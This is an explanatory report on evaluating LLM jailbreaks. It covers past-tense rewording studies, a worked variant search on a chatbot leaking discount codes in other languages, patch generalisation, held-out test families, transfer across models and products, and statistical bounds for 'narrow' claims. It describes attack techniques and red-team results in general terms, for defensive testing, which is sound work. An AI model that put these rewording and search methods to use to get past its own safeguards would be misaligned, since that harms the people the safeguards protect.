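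Engineers could trace each Log4j flaw to particular lines of code, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can point to the one that makes it refuse a request. Developers use a limited set of examples to train models to refuse, and hope the refusals extend to other wordings.

Some testers apply one kind of rewording to many requests instead of searching for variants. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a model rephrase each of 100 harmful requests as a question about the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any attempt worked. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests, 57% after one rewording, and 88% after 20. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% on the direct requests to 53% after 20 rewordings.

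The rewording worked better on some requests than on others, though. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success on every request, 20 attempts would have succeeded at least once on practically all 100 requests, so the 12 on which every attempt failed were probably harder in some way. For most of the models tested, the rewording nearly always worked on requests about hacking and fraud but was less effective on those about harassment and disinformation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests on the last two subjects contain more words that reveal they are harmful.

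Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried putting requests in the future tense. This worked for 61% of requests on GPT-4o, so most of the weakness there wasn't specific to the past tense. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it worked for only 5%. They offer two possible reasons why the past tense works better. Harmful requests in the training data may more often be about the future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent. Either would explain the result, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. A developer could test the first explanation by counting the tenses in its training data, which outsiders usually can't see.

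Researchers with full access to a model can test some causes more directly. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) studies models that take both images and text. It estimates how a model's internal activity differs between successful jailbreaks and refusals, then adds that difference while the model processes requests it had refused. In one small open model, this raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to about 80%, while adding a random change never raised it above 1.6%. This is good evidence that the internal shift helps cause the failure, which an attack success rate alone can't show. But it doesn't explain why a particular wording produces the shift, and outside testers rarely get such access to the leading commercial models.

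*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* notes that there is "little consensus" on why a jailbreak found on one model often works on others. A developer's claim that a jailbreak has a narrow cause is therefore usually a hypothesis.

### A variant search, step by step

Testers can change one thing at a time to learn a lot about the cause of a failure, even without seeing inside the model. Suppose a customer gets the shop chatbot to reveal the welcome code, one of its three secret discount codes, by sending a long message in French that also complains about a late parcel.

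The tester first reproduces the failure. Models answer with some randomness, so the tester sends the same message 20 times to the same version of the chatbot, with the same settings, and gets the code 14 times. Without this starting rate, nobody can tell later whether a fix worked or the chatbot just happened to refuse.

Next, the tester strips the message down, deleting first the complaint about the parcel and then the greeting. The code still leaks about as often after each cut. This leaves a short request in French for the welcome code. The tester can't delete the language or the choice of code, but can swap them for others.

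The tester then writes down rival hypotheses about the cause. Perhaps the safeguard is weak only in French. Perhaps it is weak in every language except English, because the shop tested it only in English. Or perhaps nobody properly told the chatbot that the welcome code was secret, and the French had nothing to do with it. All three explain the customer's report, so the tester needs variants on which they disagree:

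| Variant | If only French is weak | If every language except English is weak | If only the welcome code is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome code, in French (original) | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| Welcome code, in English | holds | holds | leaks |
| Welcome code, in German | holds | leaks | leaks |
| Staff code, in French | leaks | leaks | holds |

Sending a hundred more French requests for the welcome code would not help testers choose among the hypotheses, which all predict the same result for that request (top row). The German request tests whether the failure is narrow ("only French") or wide ("every language except English"). Suppose the English request never works, the German one works 12 times out of 20, and the French request for the staff code works 13 times. Of the three hypotheses, only "every language except English" fits these results. If none of the three new requests had worked,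 the cause would probably be some combination, such as French together with the welcome code.

The surviving hypothesis shows where to look next. The tester builds families of variants, with 20 differently worded requests in each of French, German, Polish and Turkish. For a real jailbreak, the families might be paraphrases, translations, spelling changes, different tasks or conversations of different lengths. (Twenty is only for illustration. The number needed depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to catch.)

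The tester should hide some families from the developer. If the tester hands over all four languages, the shop can train its chatbot on those messages, and a perfect score afterwards may only mean that the chatbot memorised them. So the tester sends the French and German requests and keeps the Polish and Turkish ones. If the repaired chatbot then leaks on none of the French or German requests but on 23 of the 40 others, the shop has fixed two languages without fixing the underlying cause. The tester should hold back whole families rather than a random selection of messages, because a hidden French request may be nearly identical to one the shop has already seen. But the developer can't fix failures it hasn't seen, so the tester should hand over the hidden families after the retest and write new ones for the next round.

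Some answers are hard to grade. The shop can check answers against its own codes, but there is no such simple check for a dangerous answer about chemistry. The 88% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported for GPT-4o came from an automated judge based on GPT-4. A judge based on another model gave 65%, and a simple set of rules gave 73%. The rules also counted 13% of answers to direct requests as harmful, while both model judges counted 1%. A developer and a critic who use different judges can therefore disagree about how wide a failure is, even when they grade identical answers. They should agree on the grading rule before either sees the results.

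After the fix, the tester starts again, beginning with the original message, because the fix may not have worked. Stone showed that a patch Microsoft issued for Internet Explorer in 2019 didn't stop the attack it was meant to stop. Stone also describes a second patch for a Chrome flaw that introduced another vulnerability.

A correct instruction to a language model can still fail, because nothing guarantees that the model will use it, whereas a programmer can make sure that a check added to ordinary code runs. *SkillSecurer* (2026) tests "skills", which are files of instructions that agents load for particular jobs. Unsafe behaviour occurred in 13 of 30 test runs before patching and in three afterwards. In one of those three, the patch told the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's consent, but the model ignored this instruction. In the other two, the new warning was in a troubleshooting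 section that the agent did not use before taking the unsafe action.

### How far do patches generalise?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried to repair the weakness they had found. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests and tested it on 50 others. The results depended on how much of the training material consisted of refusals:

| Share of refusals in the training material | Past-tense attacks that worked | Borderline harmless requests refused |
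|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair extended to requests the model hadn't seen in training, so it was more than memorisation. But every attack in the test used the past tense, so the result doesn't show whether the repair helped against any other rewording. The model also became much less useful, refusing more than a fifth of the borderline harmless requests at a 5% share.

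In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer can defend against a kind of attack after seeing only one example of it. For each of six kinds of jailbreak, they had a language model write up to 1,000 new attacks in the style of the example, then trained a safety classifier on the results. On average, this cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%. For altered versions of each kind, which the defence had never seen, the reduction was 93.6%. This means that for every 1,000 attacks that used to succeed, about four still would if the attacker used the known form, and about 64 if the attacker switched to the altered one.

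That is a good result for a single example, but most of it came from the generated variants. When the researchers trained the classifier on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks succeeded across both groups, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Filters that look for fixed text patterns did well against the known forms but noticeably worse against the altered ones. So a developer who receives one jailbreak should generate many variants of it before training a fix, which is itself a variant search.

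However, the 93.6% is probably too optimistic if the attacker is determined. Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks themselves, and the attacks didn't adapt to the classifier they faced. A real attacker can keep changing a jailbreak until a version gets through, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about a rapid-response system may design attacks around it.

Later tests of safety classifiers found larger gaps. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave ten publicly available classifiers 1,445 prompts, of which 145 were newly written. The most accurate classifier overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into its training data. The new prompts may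 also have been harder, since many disguised harmful requests as business or research. Someone who saw only the 91.0% would have badly overestimated how accurately the classifier classifies unfamiliar variants. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had a gap of only 6.5 points, so a drop as large as Qwen3Guard's isn't inevitable.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even more extreme case, in which a detector scored perfectly on a test set that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 examples it hadn't seen. The unseen examples were plain requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, so the drop may partly reflect a different task and not just new attacks. The result is still a good reason to keep test families hidden from the people who build the fix.

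Unlike these classifier tests, *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) followed individual repaired failures and their close relatives. The researchers collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given a usable harmful answer, and they generated 29 related prompts for each case they tested. Nineteen were harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven changes to punctuation, spelling or letter case. The other ten were harmless prompts that shared the original's structure or its alarming words. A good patch should make the model refuse the original and all 19 variants while still answering the ten harmless prompts. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful prompts and 0% on the harmless ones.

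They then tried four ways of patching a model by adjusting its internal activity as it runs. Patches that were good at blocking the harmful variants often made the model refuse similar harmless requests too, even when its score on a standard general-knowledge test hardly changed. So a developer may be right that a fix "did not affect general performance" and still have made the model worse for people whose work resembles the attack. Anthropic's new Fable 5 classifier had a similar side effect on ordinary coding.

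All 19 PatchBench variants ask for the same harmful thing in different words, so they test only robustness to rewording. A patch could get a perfect score even if the same technique still worked on another harmful task.

Some fixes do seem to work beyond the cases they were built from. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks* describes a defence built from examples of one category of harm, such as violence, that also protected the model against four categories not used to build it. The test covered only one small model and five categories from a single dataset, so the result may not hold elsewhere. But it would make sense if different jailbreaks produce the same internal shift, because removing that shift would then be a bit like removing the message feature from Log4j.

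Developers of commercial safeguards are also trying to block whole classes of attack. The 2026 successor to Sharma and colleagues' classifiers evaluates each output together with the conversation that led to it, in order to catch attacks that disguise a harmful answer so that it looks harmless when read alone. Such a defence doesn't depend on recognising particular wording, so it has a better chance against variants that nobody has reported yet.

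### Automated search at scale

People can write only a limited number of variants, so developers increasingly use computers to search for them. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 years of work for one Nvidia A100 chip, to look for universal jailbreaks. Its programs generated candidate attacks and improved them using several search methods, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score.

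OpenAI then tested whether the jailbreaks it had found worked on many cybersecurity tasks and whether they made the model worse at those tasks. With blocking turned off, the best jailbreak barely lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the CyberGym exercises, from 83.6% to 83.0%. This check matters because some jailbreaks get a model to cooperate but leave it too confused to be useful. Counting solved tasks is also a stricter test than checking whether the model refused.

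This jailbreak's success rate fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Like Anthropic's 99% figure for the Fable 5 fix, that result covers only the known attack. To learn whether the fix also stopped variants of the jailbreak, OpenAI would have to test variants it didn't use to design the fix.

OpenAI says it continues automated red-teaming throughout deployment. In August 2026 it described GPT-Red, a model it trains to discover new attacks by playing against defending models. GPT-Red is strongest at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. A system like this could generate new families of tests after every patch, which would make it harder for a developer to fix only the examples it has seen.

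Computing time is a poor measure of how much of the problem a search has covered. After 700,000 GPU hours of searching and the repairs that followed, UK AISI's testers kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and watch the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. Ordinary attackers don't have this access, so the testers' speed is a bad estimate of how fast a criminal would succeed.

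## How do testers find out whether a failure carries over to other tasks and models?

To test for transfer, testers try the same technique on a different task, model or setting, whereas in a variant search they mostly reword the same harmful request.

| What the tester changes | Example | Claim that a success refutes |
|---|---|---|
| The task | A technique that produced one kind of malware, tried on phishing and sabotage | "It unlocks only this behaviour" |
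| The model | The developer's cheaper model, its next model, a rival's model | "Only this model has the flaw" |
| The setting | The chat app, the programming interface, an agent with tools | "It only happens in this product" |

One clear success refutes the claim in the right-hand column, but a failure supports it much less, because the technique may only have needed a small adjustment. Testers therefore have to decide in advance how much adjustment to allow. If they allow none, they will miss jailbreaks that an attacker could adapt in a minute. If an expert spends a day rebuilding the technique for each of ten tasks, ten successes look more like ten narrow jailbreaks than one broad one.

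OpenAI defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on many requests without being redesigned for each, but doesn't specify how much change counts as a redesign. Testers can avoid having to decide this by recording how long each new task took. If the first task took six hours and the next nine took five minutes each, the technique is broad.

### A battery of harmful tasks

To measure breadth, a tester runs the technique on a battery, which is a fixed list of requests the model should refuse. The list needs to cover different kinds of harm, since 50 requests for ransomware would show little more about breadth than one would. For cybersecurity, a tester could use Anthropic's published account of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It lists nine groups of prohibited uses, such as malware, stolen data and sabotage of power or water systems, and nine groups of work that security professionals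 also do, such as developing exploits. Five requests from each group would make a battery of 90.

As baselines, the tester also needs to know how many requests the model answers without the jailbreak and how many an unguarded version of the same model can answer. Suppose a technique gets useful answers to 25 of the 40 requests in a battery, or 62.5%. The model might have answered six of those 25 without any jailbreak, and the unguarded version might answer only 30 of the 40 because the other ten are beyond its abilities. The technique could then have unlocked at most 24 requests, and it unlocked 19 of them, or 79%. A developer who calls a jailbreak "universal" at 75% could classify this one either way by choosing which percentage to use.

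Outsiders can rarely measure the second baseline, because developers don't release unguarded versions of their best models. OpenAI did give UK AISI "helpful-only" models, which lack some of the usual safeguards, when the institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse.

### Six hours on GPT-5.5

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6, with a set of requests that OpenAI supplied. According to OpenAI, the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious cybersecurity request in the set. The jailbreak also worked when the model was acting as an agent over many turns, so it carried over to a different setting as well as different tasks.

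The jailbroken model, GPT-5.5, was capable. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, in separate capability tests by UK AISI, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack, though nobody was defending the simulated network.

OpenAI doesn't report how many requests the set contained or how often the jailbreak worked on each. It also chose the requests, which would have been a serious weakness in the test if the jailbreak had failed. A developer has probably trained its safeguards on material similar to its own list, so an attack that fails there might still work on requests the developer never thought of. This is much less of a concern when an attack succeeds on the whole list.

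OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI couldn't verify that the final configuration worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. In the same document, OpenAI says that the launch configuration blocked "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks" from its external red-teaming campaigns. OpenAI describes those campaigns separately from UK AISI's test, so the statement doesn't show that UK AISI's universal jailbreak no longer worked. The fix may have worked, but no outsider had confirmed it when OpenAI published the document.

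### Several rounds on GPT-5.6

UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking the system again after OpenAI changed it. Some of the universal jailbreaks it found let the model carry out long agent tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

Each round after the first also tested whether the previous fix blocked other attacks, and each time UK AISI found another universal jailbreak. This makes it unlikely that the safeguards had only a few isolated gaps, because the institute should then have needed longer and longer to find the next one. OpenAI says only that the work "often" took hours, and gives neither the number of rounds nor the time each took, so readers can't tell whether jailbreaks were becoming scarcer. It also doesn't say whether the later jailbreaks resembled the earlier ones, but UK AISI expected more testing to find "similar"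 jailbreaks, which suggests that at least some did.

Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, starting on June 3, 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI published the results. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. That statement covers only known jailbreaks, so it is compatible with UK AISI's more pessimistic forecast about undiscovered ones.

All these testers had privileged access to the safeguards, so the speed at which they found jailbreaks is unrepresentative, but the access has much less effect on how broadly those jailbreaks work. Once a tester has used the monitor's reasoning to build a jailbreak, someone without that access can send the same messages and should get much the same answers, at least until OpenAI notices and bans the account. A critic can therefore cite these results as evidence that broad jailbreaks existed.

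Some kinds of access affect what a successful jailbreak means. In the biology tests, OpenAI let UK AISI switch off selected safeguards to examine the others separately. A jailbreak that works with one layer switched off gets past the remaining layers but may still fail against the complete system, so testers need to report which safeguards were running.

### Biology, cybersecurity and everything else

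A technique can look narrow or broad depending on which subject the tester tries. In a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse but ten minutes on other harms. Testers would have disagreed about whether that model was robust if some had tried only biology and others only the other harms. Davies thinks this is part of why developers' reports and social media posts give such different impressions of the same model.

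Davies argues that investment explains such gaps better than the models' intelligence does. Part of the evidence is a competition that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran with the security company Gray Swan, in which more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. UK AISI also tested two models released six months apart, and took ten minutes to jailbreak one and more than seven hours to jailbreak the other. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this difference as a 40-fold increase in effort, and notes that such gains apply to certain categories of harmful request. The institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

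Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and the 40-fold figure is an example. The team spent the ten minutes trying a public attack it already knew, while the seven hours included developing a new one, so part of the gap is the difference between looking up an attack and inventing one. The gap still matters in practice because an attacker who can look one up has an easier job.

When a technique that works for cybersecurity fails for biology, the cause may therefore be the biology classifier more than any limit of the technique. The same technique might still work for fraud, harassment and a dozen other subjects that have no dedicated classifier. To support a general claim that the vulnerability is narrow, a tester has to sample every subject that has its own safeguards and several that don't.

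Nor does a model's ranking of subjects have to carry over to its successor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports what happened when it ran a fixed set of attacks on several models with the outer safeguards removed. The figures are the percentage of attacks that each model refused:

| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
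| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

Cybersecurity was GPT-5.6 Sol's strongest subject and is GPT-6 Astra's weakest. GPT-6 Sol refuses more of the biology attacks than its smaller sibling Luna but fewer of the cybersecurity ones, so nobody can say which of the two resists attacks better without naming the subject. (OpenAI warns that Luna may score well partly because it refuses too much in general.)

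The older model's terrible scores need careful interpretation, because OpenAI had attacker models write these prompts specifically to beat GPT models, so the earlier ones were bound to do badly. To check that the newer models had learned to resist more than the attacks they were trained on, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each set from an attacker it had not used to produce training data.

The scores also leave out the monitors that protect the real product. On a separate set of difficult examples, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. So on these two tests, the model was much weaker on biology than on cybersecurity, but the monitor was stronger on biology. A jailbreak that works only against the model would probably carry over to biology when the monitor is off and be stopped when it is on.

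### Siblings and successors

Models in one family can have different safeguards. All three GPT-5.6 models have the two-stage monitor. Sol and Terra also have classifiers that track the model's internal activity while it writes, but Luna, the cheapest, does not. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ. A jailbreak that fails on Sol might therefore work on Luna, and retraining Sol's classifier to catch a new jailbreak won't by itself protect Terra. Users can also switch models easily, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex offer to retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

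Testers usually check a successor model by replaying old jailbreaks on it. 0DIN runs its whole catalogue on each new model and reports that 130 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. If its counts are right, most jailbreaks that worked on one Claude model eventually failed on later ones, but a few still worked after two or more upgrades.

0DIN has a commercial interest in these counts and advertises its scanner in the same post, though it also credits Anthropic with real progress. It doesn't give the size of its catalogue, so readers can't convert the counts into rates, and it doesn't explain what it means by a jailbreak that "worked". Eleven entries could be variations of one weakness rather than separate weaknesses.

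0DIN treats eleven as a minimum, but the true number could also be lower, because some of the eleven answers may have come from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, and 91 of the jailbreaks work on it. 0DIN does not say whether it excluded answers from Opus 4.8.

A more basic limit of replays is that developers can train against attacks they already know. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks on ExploitBench, a test in which the model has to turn known flaws into working exploits. None produced a qualifying exploit, and neither did systematic variations on established attacks. New searches nevertheless found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, which OpenAI then mitigated.

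### Rival models and the CERT/CC note

In April 2025 two jailbreaks turned out to work on most of the best-known chatbots. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that coordinates reports of software flaws, described them in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211). It lists the first as affecting ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral, and the second as affecting all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC infers a "systemic weakness" because almost exactly the same wording worked on each service.

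CERT/CC had notified five of the developers on March 6, seven weeks before it published, and Meta and X later. Their answers, as the note records them, don't amount to much:

| Developer | Status, first jailbreak | Status, second jailbreak | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not affected | Unknown | A "traditional jailbreak attack", not an architectural flaw |
| Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | None received |
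| Google | Unknown | Unknown | None received |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | None received |
| Mistral AI | Unknown | Unknown | None received |
| OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | None received |
| X | Unknown | Unknown | None received |

Microsoft, which makes Copilot, isn't in the list of replies. Elsewhere in the note, CERT/CC says various affected vendors have provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. It doesn't name them, and it prints only DeepSeek's statement.

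DeepSeek was partly answering a different question, whether its model had leaked a secret. The report it received apparently included what looked like the model's internal settings, and DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up, which may well be right. It then classed the problem as an ordinary jailbreak. The note lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although CERT/CC's own description includes DeepSeek among the affected services.

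Whether a flaw is "architectural" has little bearing on its scope. An architectural flaw might affect only one company's product, while this ordinary jailbreak reportedly affected eight services. If the same wording works on models that different companies built separately, the most likely cause is something the companies share, such as similar methods for training models to refuse. Each developer can then truthfully say that the flaw isn't unique to its model, which means the flaw is broader than if it affected that model alone.

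CERT/CC doesn't report success rates or how many requests were tried, so its note is much better evidence that the jailbreaks work across models than that they work across tasks. The note lists drugs, weapons, phishing emails and malware as subjects an attacker could ask about. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought their systemic nature increased the risk. The note dates from 2025, and few of the models behind the listed services are still in use, so the list shows how easily a jailbreak could carry over between developers' models then, not which services are vulnerable now.

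### Apps, programming interfaces and agents

Developers can put different safeguards around the same model in different products. For example, OpenAI's rules for restricting or banning accounts vary between products. The extreme case is a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. Davies reports much less progress in protecting these models, because attackers can alter them directly and remove any guardrails.

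OpenAI has published one direct comparison of a model's safeguards in different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). It ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex and in the harness for "dots", agents that keep working in the background. The safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and attack exercises in both. They blocked 87.5% of requests for high-risk cyber activity in dots and 85% in Codex.

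This is reassuring about the safeguards' average performance, but the safeguards could miss 8% of requests in each harness without missing the same ones. OpenAI also describes the test as using "defensive use evaluations", not known jailbreaks. Testers can only find out whether a particular jailbreak works in both settings by trying it in both.

### Who writes the list and grades the answers?

A developer decides what its safeguards cover, and a test battery based on that decision will leave out everything else. For example, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud, so a technique that helped with every kind of scam could score zero on the 90-request battery described earlier. That score would be reasonable for judging the cybersecurity classifiers, but misleading as evidence that the technique was harmless elsewhere.

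Results can also change a lot when an outsider writes the test requests. SecureBio, which works to prevent biological threats, tested the safeguarded version of GPT-5.6 Sol on requests that it thought a model should refuse. According to OpenAI, the system refused 66.2% of them, while OpenAI's monitor caught 94.8% of OpenAI's own biology examples. The two figures measure slightly different things, and OpenAI may deliberately allow some requests that SecureBio would refuse. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would not know about the disagreement.

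The grading rule can matter even more than the list of tasks. Suppose a technique gets something other than a refusal on 18 of 20 tasks, detailed and accurate help on nine, and a complete working result on two. The technique looks nearly universal if any response other than a refusal counts as a success, but narrow if only a complete working result does.

Testers use both kinds of rule. SecureBio's test counts any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, though SecureBio has pointed out that such answers can vary greatly in risk. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's four private testing organisations had to show that a jailbreak unlocked prohibited behaviour and then measure whether the model kept its abilities, using ExploitBench for cybersecurity. They found no jailbreaks that met the criteria. This is a strong result against complete attacks, but the criteria might have excluded a jailbreak that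 gave a skilled attacker one useful piece of an exploit. Testers can avoid much of this problem by publishing the counts at each level, such as 18, nine and two, and letting readers choose which to use.

### When the system changes during the test

Developers often patch a model while outsiders are still testing it, which can make a broad jailbreak look narrow. Suppose a tester plans to try a technique on 30 tasks over two days. On the first day it works on 12 of 15. Overnight the developer blocks it, and on the second day it works on none of the other 15. The technique worked on 80% of tasks before the patch, but the combined rate is only 40%, which suggests moderate breadth. To catch this, the tester can rerun the original successful request at the start and end of each session. If it has stopped working, the later failures aren't evidence about the technique's original breadth.

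The technique can also change. Anthropic reports that government testers from CAISI and UK AISI built an automated system that refines attacks step by step, and used it to turn a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. A jailbreak that fails on most test tasks today may therefore be an early version of one that works on them. If a developer classifies it as narrow and leaves it unfixed, attackers can try to refine it in the same way.

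## How much testing does a claim of narrowness need?

A developer who calls a jailbreak narrow has usually tried to widen it and failed. Those failures support the claim, but how strongly depends on how many variants the testers tried, how different the variants were and how the testers chose them.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester tries 300 variants of a reported jailbreak, picked independently and at random, and none works. If a share p of all such variants would work, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300. For p = 5%, that chance is about one in five million, so the result practically rules out a rate that high. For p = 0.1%, it is 74%, so the result is hardly any evidence against a rate that low.

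Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean run, meaning one with no successes, would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

This 1% is the 95% upper bound. For any large number of tests n, the bound is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

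Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients were in the trial and how long it lasted. Thoroughness matters in jailbreak testing too, because if the grader misses half of all successful attacks, 300 clean results support a bound no lower than 2%.

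### Are 300 variants really 300 tests?

The calculation assumes that each variant is a separate test. But testers build variants in families, such as translations or paraphrases, and members of one family often succeed or fail together. Suppose the 300 variants form ten families of 30, and within each family either every variant works or none does. Trying all 30 then reveals no more than trying one, so the tester has really run ten tests:

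1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

So the same 300 failures are compatible with about a quarter of all families working. (The shortcut 3/n would give 30%, because it is inaccurate for small n.)

Most families are probably somewhere in between. Survey statisticians handle this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation between its members, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even with a weak correlation of ρ = 0.1, the 300 variants count as only about 77 independent ones, and the bound is about 4%. With ρ = 0.5, they count as about 19, and the bound is 14%.

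A tester can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because 300 failures look the same whether or not the variants are related. A developer can estimate it roughly by running the variants on the model from before the fix, when some of them still worked. If whole families succeeded or failed together then, the developer should count families instead of variants. Testing new families is a better use of time than adding members to old ones. With 100 families of three, the bound would be about 3% even if the members of each family always agreed.

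All these bounds cover only the kinds of variant the tester thought of. If 300 translations and paraphrases all failed but nobody tried spreading the request over several messages, the tests give no upper bound on how often spreading it would work.

### Low rates and patient attackers

A failure rate of 0.1% sounds low, but an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts at that rate succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. This table shows what an attacker with 1,000 attempts could still achieve if the true rate were at the upper bound:

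| Independent tests, all failed | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | about 5% |

To limit the attacker's chance of success to 5%, the developer needs about 58 clean tests for every attempt the attacker can make. Banning accounts to reduce the number of attempts may take less work than running more tests.

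The average success rate also doesn't show how many requests are at risk. Suppose a jailbreak works on 1% of attempts across 100 harmful requests. It might work every time on one request and never on the other 99, so it would stay narrow no matter how many times an attacker tried. But if it works 1% of the time on every request, 1,000 attempts at each would unlock almost all of them. A tester who tries each request once should expect one success in both cases.

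Testers have to repeat each request to tell these cases apart. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and predicted how many requests would succeed at least once within 1,000 attempts. They fitted a smooth curve, called a beta distribution, to the spread of success rates across requests, which allows for requests whose chance of success is small but not zero. Extrapolating from each request's own success rate would treat a request that failed 100 times as one that will never succeed.

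In their formula, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded is multiplied by (n/N)^α as the number of attempts rises from n to N, where α comes from the fitted curve. If half the requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the share that have not succeeded after 1,000 is 0.5 × (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 20%. Across three automated attacks, two models and two graders, the predictions differed from the true figure by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method.

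The experiment also shows how a test with few attempts can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters in the request worked less often on the first try than an attack written by a specially trained model. By the fifteenth try, random altering had overtaken the model-written attack, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the model-written attack. Both models in the study are small and old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but testers can apply the method to any model that allows enough attempts.

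### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A run with no successes can still be informative, because some failed prompts come much closer to working than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the model would give a particular harmful answer, even when that probability was far below 1%. They then tracked how the highest probability grew as they included more prompts.

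Suppose the most effective prompt in 100 works with probability 10^−6, and the most effective in 1,000 works with probability 10^−4. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size. Jones and colleagues rely on a pattern in which the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The best prompt in 10,000 should then have an exponent of about 2.7, a probability of 0.2%, and the best in 100,000 an exponent of about 1.8, or 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest values in the small test.

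To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how well the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would work. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when going from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was still about fiftyfold, because some misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of following the most effective ones, was off by about 250-fold. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method.

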